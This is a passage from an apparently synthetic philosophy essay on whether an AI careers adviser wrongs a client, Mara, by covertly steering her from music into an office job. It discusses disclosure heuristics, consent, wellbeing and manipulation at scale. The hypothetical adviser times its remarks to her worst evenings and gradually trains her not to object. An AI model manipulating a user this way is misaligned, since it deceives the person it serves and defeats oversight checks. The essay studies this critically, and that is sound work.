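Mara could get more help from someone who wants her to stay in music, because that person has a motive to find the three missing facts. Disclosure would help that person too. With the scoring rule and the full record of the conversations, they could look for steering that Mara no longer minds.

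### Using only influence one would be willing to disclose

Anthropic has published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. As worded in May 2026, it treats influence as "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude wouldn't feel comfortable sharing it or expects the person to be upset if they learned about it. Anthropic calls this a heuristic and acknowledges that the line between manipulative and respectful influence can be complicated.

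In the October version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI says it will not allow people to use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. This rule doesn't rely on an imagined disclosure. OpenAI's summary of the document adds that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and help people make their own best decisions. In the October version, OpenAI also promises transparency about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, but only for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. If another company had built Mara's adviser on an OpenAI model, the adviser would be covered by the ban on manipulation but not by the promise of transparency.

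A ban doesn't define what counts as manipulation, but Anthropic's heuristic gives a model a test to apply to a particular message. The test gives the right answer early in version A, because Mara would be upset to learn that the adviser saved its remarks about money for the evenings when she felt worst. She would probably also be upset about how the facts in version B were selected, even though they are all true.

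The heuristic misses some manipulation that happens in the open. Mike is comfortable making Janice feel guilty because he thinks she should, and she would learn nothing new if he admitted it. The heuristic also flags some kind acts. A man who keeps inviting a grieving friend to dinner, partly to stop him drinking alone, might not want to tell him that reason. Neither problem is serious if the rule is used only to decide when a model should look more closely.

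A greater difficulty is that an influencer can shape both of the reactions the heuristic depends on. A developer can train a system to be comfortable with what it does. Mara isn't upset by the end of two years because the adviser has spent that time teaching her not to mind, so a remark about money that would have raised a red flag in the first month no longer does.

One remedy is to apply the question to the teaching, by asking whether Mara would have been upset in the first week to learn that the adviser was going to change her idea of good advice so that she wouldn't object later. She almost certainly would have been. Asked this way, the heuristic works like Garnett's recursive clause. The question also has to cover the whole course of influence, since she might not mind any single step.

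Testing whether people would be upset to learn of an influence works better when a system sincerely applies the test to itself before acting. The system can then stop before it has changed anyone's reaction, and it gains nothing by evading its own rule. If an operator instead trained its adviser to reduce the number of clients upset by a disclosure, it would be rewarding the adviser for preparing clients to take the news well.

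## Whether beneficial and endorsed steering still wrongs a person

Suppose the adviser in version C, which steers Mara for her own good, is right that the job will suit her. A few years later she sleeps better, has paid off her debts and likes her colleagues. When she learns the full history of how she came to want the job, she says she is grateful. It isn't obvious what she could complain about.

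### The case that she has no complaint

The simplest defence of the adviser, that nobody got hurt, is not enough on its own. It assumes that manipulation is wrong only when it harms people, which implies that manipulating them for their own good is never even slightly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few if any defenders of that view. But the adviser's defender can add that Mara approves of what happened, and that her parents, bandmates and landlord would otherwise have shaped her ideas about work without asking her permission.

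Most people who think the adviser wronged Mara would probably say it interfered with her autonomy. Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate or deceive people has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Her first point is that manipulators don't take away the target's choice, and usually depend on the target to make one. *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (Renzo, 2021) gives an example. Al dislikes Clint, so he gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. In a second version, an optical illusion gives her equally convincing evidence. Bianca reasons the same way and makes her own decision both times. If the illusion doesn't undermine her autonomy, it is hard to see how Al does. A wet winter of half-empty venues might also have made a salary look like relief to Mara, and nobody would say the winter had made her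 choice for her.

Buss's second point is that autonomous people wouldn't rationally refuse all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romance, which often involves manipulation and may even require it. Someone who waits a day before answering a message to avoid seeming too keen is managing the other person's feelings, and few people would want such behavior to disappear entirely.

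Martin and Strudler disagree with Buss in *Much Ado About Truth*, asking why we shouldn't say that wrongful seduction is wrong because it deceives, and that deception is wrong because it violates autonomy. This reply helps Mara only if the adviser deceived her, and the adviser may never have said anything false. Another reply is that the manipulation autonomous people would accept isn't the wrongful kind. That seems right, and it limits how far the comparison with romance can defend the adviser. Two people in a courtship know roughly what is going on and can influence each other, whereas Mara doesn't know and has no comparable influence over the adviser.

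Shlomo Cohen goes further than Buss, claiming in his 2025 book that manipulation is "not even typically bad" and only seems bad because people think of the most extreme examples. For him, manipulation includes using a non-rational influence to calm another person's insecurities so that a conversation can go well. In a later article, *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. He calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate where rational persuasion would fail.

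If the word covers that much, Cohen is probably right about the typical case. But covertly influencing somebody's career for two years is very different from putting a nervous guest at ease. By Cohen's criteria, version C is almost as much like operating a machine as version A is, so he could easily count it among the extreme examples.

### The case that the adviser wrongs her

An act is pro tanto wrong if there is a moral reason against it, even if other reasons outweigh that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving, who manipulates her into staying away. Irving probably does the right thing, but it would have been better if he had helped her without manipulating her, which suggests that there was a moral reason against the manipulation.

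Version C is harder to justify. Irving helped Tonya keep to a decision she had already made, whereas the adviser reversed Mara's. The adviser also had two years to tell Mara that she would probably be happier in the job, and why.

Telling her might not have worked, though. In the invented figures from earlier, steering succeeds 80% of the time and ordinary advice 30%. Out of 100 clients who would all do better in the job, steering would lead 80 to take it and advice would lead 30, so an adviser that refused to steer would leave 50 more people with worse lives. Anyone who thinks version C is wrong on balance has to believe that the complaint outweighs that loss.

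Renzo thinks there is a serious complaint even if Buss is right about autonomy. Bianca may be equally responsible for attacking Clint whether Al or an illusion misled her, but only Al would have wronged her. Al would therefore owe her something, and if Clint could defend himself by harming either Al or Bianca, he should harm Al. This answers the comparison with the wet winter well. Even if the comparison shows that Mara's choice is as much her own in both cases, she can have a complaint against the adviser's operator that she couldn't have against the weather.

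For Renzo, the wrong is exploiting people's agency, which can happen even when they do the right thing, but for the wrong reason. For instance, someone might get a colleague to support an anti-discrimination policy by appealing only to the colleague's wish to impress the boss. Mara seems to be in the colleague's position. The job is right for her because it suits her, but she took it partly because she had come to see giving up music as part of growing up.

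In 2025 work quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Renzo extends this to kind manipulators. Someone who manipulates you may have your happiness as their goal, but they still haven't left you free to decide whether and how to pursue your own goals. "I am still imposing my end on you," he writes. The imposition must lie in the method, since an honest careers adviser also hopes to make her clients happy. She tells them what she hopes for and why, and they can turn her down.

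It's less clear that Renzo's account covers everything the adviser did. In the 2021 paper he discusses only manipulators who mislead people about what their existing values require. He sets aside the implanting of new values, as in the brainwashing of child soldiers, and doubts that the two are the same kind of thing, though he admits that the line between them can be hard to draw. The adviser did some of both. Where it changed Mara's values, she may now respond well to the reasons her new values give her, and Renzo would need a further argument to claim that the adviser turned her agency against her.

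Robert Noggle holds that manipulation is bad because it induces mistakes and mistakes are bad. Mara's conclusion that the job suits her is true, but she made some mistakes on the way to it. On the evenings after bad rehearsals, music looked worse to her than it was. She also took the adviser's warmth for a reaction to what she had said, when it was a means of changing her. These mistakes did her little harm, and a more careful adviser could have avoided causing them. Suppose the adviser had never affected her beliefs and had only made office life attractive to her, by being especially good company whenever regular hours came up. Liking regular hours isn't true or false, and it would serve her well. Noggle would have trouble finding a mistake here, yet this adviser seems at least as intrusive as the original. In his Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Noggle mentions a similar worry, that an account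 based on mistakes may not explain why people experience manipulation as a violation.

### Which right could the adviser have infringed?

According to Parmer's *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024), Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right the target has against interference. In one of her cases, a saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. In another, a basketball player taunts a cautious opponent until he takes bad risks. Both tactics make the target reason worse, but Gibert thinks neither wrongs the target.

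The adviser might have infringed a right not to be misled. Gibert relies on this right in a case where Molly and her friend Sue both like Tom, who is short. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, so that he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of such rights, and that it will be very hard to find one that forbids misleading people but permits manipulating them. The right also covers too little in Mara's case. It would explain what was wrong with letting her misunderstand the adviser's warmth, but not what was wrong with making regular hours attractive to her.

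A right against interference with one's mind would cover both. But to apply it, we would need to know which influences count as interference, and a friend's warmth influences Mara in much the same way as the adviser's does.

The most promising candidate is a right that comes from the relationship. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. Mara went to the adviser for advice and told it things she would never have told a salesperson, such as how low she felt after rehearsals, and it used this knowledge to change her. A rival who unsettled her before an audition might have used some of the same techniques, but would have had a much better excuse. Parmer, who explains the basketball case in a similar way, thinks manipulation is wrong unless something justifies or exempts it. The conventions of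 a competition can exempt it, he thinks, but no such convention covers careers advice.

Mara can therefore complain that she asked for advice and got something else. She has this complaint even if the job turns out well and she is grateful for it, just as a patient can be glad of an operation and still object that she never agreed to it.

### What approval afterwards can show

If Mara had agreed beforehand, the adviser would have had her permission. Her later approval can't give permission retroactively. It may be evidence that she would have agreed if asked, or it may be a kind of forgiveness, which implies that the adviser wronged her. If the steering produced her approval, it isn't good evidence, because she would now approve whether or not she would have agreed at the start. If the adviser taught her to think of good advice as coaching, it produced at least some of her gratitude.

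Her gratitude is also weak evidence that she is better off. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines staying home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regretting it. That doesn't show he had the better evening, because he might never have regretted the party either. He suggests comparing how glad he would have been in each case.

Comparing the two lives is difficult in Mara's case because the adviser spent two years helping her to like one of them. Suppose she rates her life in the job at 8 out of 10 and would have rated a life in music at 6, so the job looks better by 2 points. If two years of equally skilful encouragement would have raised the musician's life to 8 as well, the 2 points came from the encouragement, not the job. To show that steering her was worth it, the operator would have to compare her present life with the one she would have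 had if the adviser had put the same effort into helping her with music.

In Parfit's best-known case on this subject, he injects you with a drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. He gives you ample supplies. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful, though going without would soon hurt. On a theory that measures how well a life goes by adding up satisfied desires, he has greatly benefited you, because you have a very strong desire every day and it is always satisfied. Parfit finds this implausible and prefers to count only global preferences, which concern one's life as a whole or a large part of it. You would rather not become an addict, and afterwards you would rather be cured, so on this version of the theory he hasn't benefited you.

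Mara doesn't want to be cured, so to make the drug more like her adviser, suppose it also makes people glad to be addicts. Before the injection they prefer a life without the drug, and afterwards a life with it. When preferences conflict, Parfit would go by the stronger one, so on his view a powerful enough drug would make addiction the better life. Counting global preferences therefore protects people from an influencer that creates only cravings, but not from one that also creates approval. Designs that let a person's final self judge have the same weakness.

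*An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, by Heathwood, describes an offer even closer to version C. A billionaire will move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends and a career you don't want, and you can never go back. He will also give you a "complacency pill" that gradually makes you want all of it and stop missing your old life. If we judge each life by the desires you would have while living it, the new one could easily count as better. Judging both lives by your present desires avoids this, but it brings back the mistake about the party, because the reader of *King Lear* would always be right to have stayed at home and the partygoer right to have gone out.

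On another view of wellbeing, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of possible bad things include being manipulated. On such a view, the steering itself made Mara's life worse in one respect, though she may still be better off overall. The view also explains why she is luckier than the addict. Sleep, solvency and good colleagues are worth having even apart from her wanting them, whereas the daily dose only satisfies a craving. If the operator measures wellbeing only by asking clients how satisfied they are, the adviser can score well by creating desires and then satisfying them, as the drug does.

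The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have raised this problem about public policy. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how choices are presented, often say that a good nudge leaves people better off by their own judgment. But a policy can change people's preferences, and they may then approve of it only because it changed them. If they would have come to approve of the opposite policy just as much, a government can't choose between the two by asking them afterwards.

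### Agreeing in advance

Suppose Mara had instead agreed in the first week that the adviser could steer her towards whatever work it predicted would suit her, without telling her when it was doing so. This would answer most of the complaints. The adviser would be pursuing a goal she had given it, she would have waived the relevant rights, and steering would be part of the relationship she had agreed to. Samantha made this kind of agreement when she asked a hypnotist to help her stop smoking.

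Asking first would also save much of the benefit. If 60 of the 100 clients agreed, the adviser could steer those 60, of whom 48 would end up in the job, and give ordinary advice to the other 40, of whom 12 would. That makes 60 people, compared with 80 if it steered everyone and 30 if it steered nobody. (This assumes that steering works equally well on people who have agreed to it, which may be optimistic.)

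Mara's agreement has to be valid, and medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates consent, so the adviser couldn't steer her into signing. Samantha also knew what result she was asking for, whereas Mara's agreement covers any career that would suit her, and perhaps any change of character that would help her enjoy it. The broader the agreement, the less she can have understood what she was agreeing to.

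Being able to withdraw also protects Mara less than it protects a medical patient, because treatment doesn't normally affect whether a patient wants to stop it, while the adviser influences whether Mara wants to cancel. A narrower agreement would protect her better, such as one that let the adviser work on her fear of offices for three months but not on how much she cares about music.

Even valid consent settles only whether the adviser wrongs Mara. Someone who accepts the billionaire's offer with full understanding can't complain that he forced a new life on her, but her friends may still think she made a terrible decision. Consent also doesn't change who picks the preference. The adviser would still have chosen the job for Mara, although it would have been carrying out her plan.

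### One influencer and millions of people

Now suppose the adviser has ten million clients and steers each of them towards a life it predicts will suit them.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. The Kantian reason is that it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfare reason is that it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are directly at stake. The welfare reason has little force against version C, where we assumed that the adviser is right about Mara. It has much more force against an operator with ten million clients, because in practice nobody can assume that the operator is right about them.

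Human mentors also get things wrong, but not all in the same way. If one mentor in 20 has a badly mistaken idea of a good life, and each has the same number of clients, 500,000 of the ten million get bad guidance and can compare themselves with the rest. If everyone uses one adviser with a 1 in 20 chance of being as badly mistaken, the expected number is still 500,000, but either nobody gets bad guidance or all ten million do. If all ten million do, the adviser will also have made most of them grateful, so few will be in a position to notice.

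Steering on this scale also affects people who never used the adviser. Each musician who leaves for a steady job may be better off, but if enough leave one town, its last venue closes and the musicians who stayed have nowhere to play.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, says manipulation appears to undermine the consent that democratic legitimacy depends on. He is mainly discussing candidates, parties and governments, but a careers adviser could have a similar effect without intending to. If ten million people have learned from it that sensible adults give up music, many of them will vote accordingly when a council proposes to cut its arts budget. Schools and television also shape voters' values. But there are many of them, they often disagree, and anyone can read a curriculum or watch a programme, whereas outsiders can't easily examine ten million private conversations.

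Advance consent doesn't fully answer these objections, because a client who agrees to let the adviser steer her can't consent for the musicians who stayed or the voters who lose the council vote.
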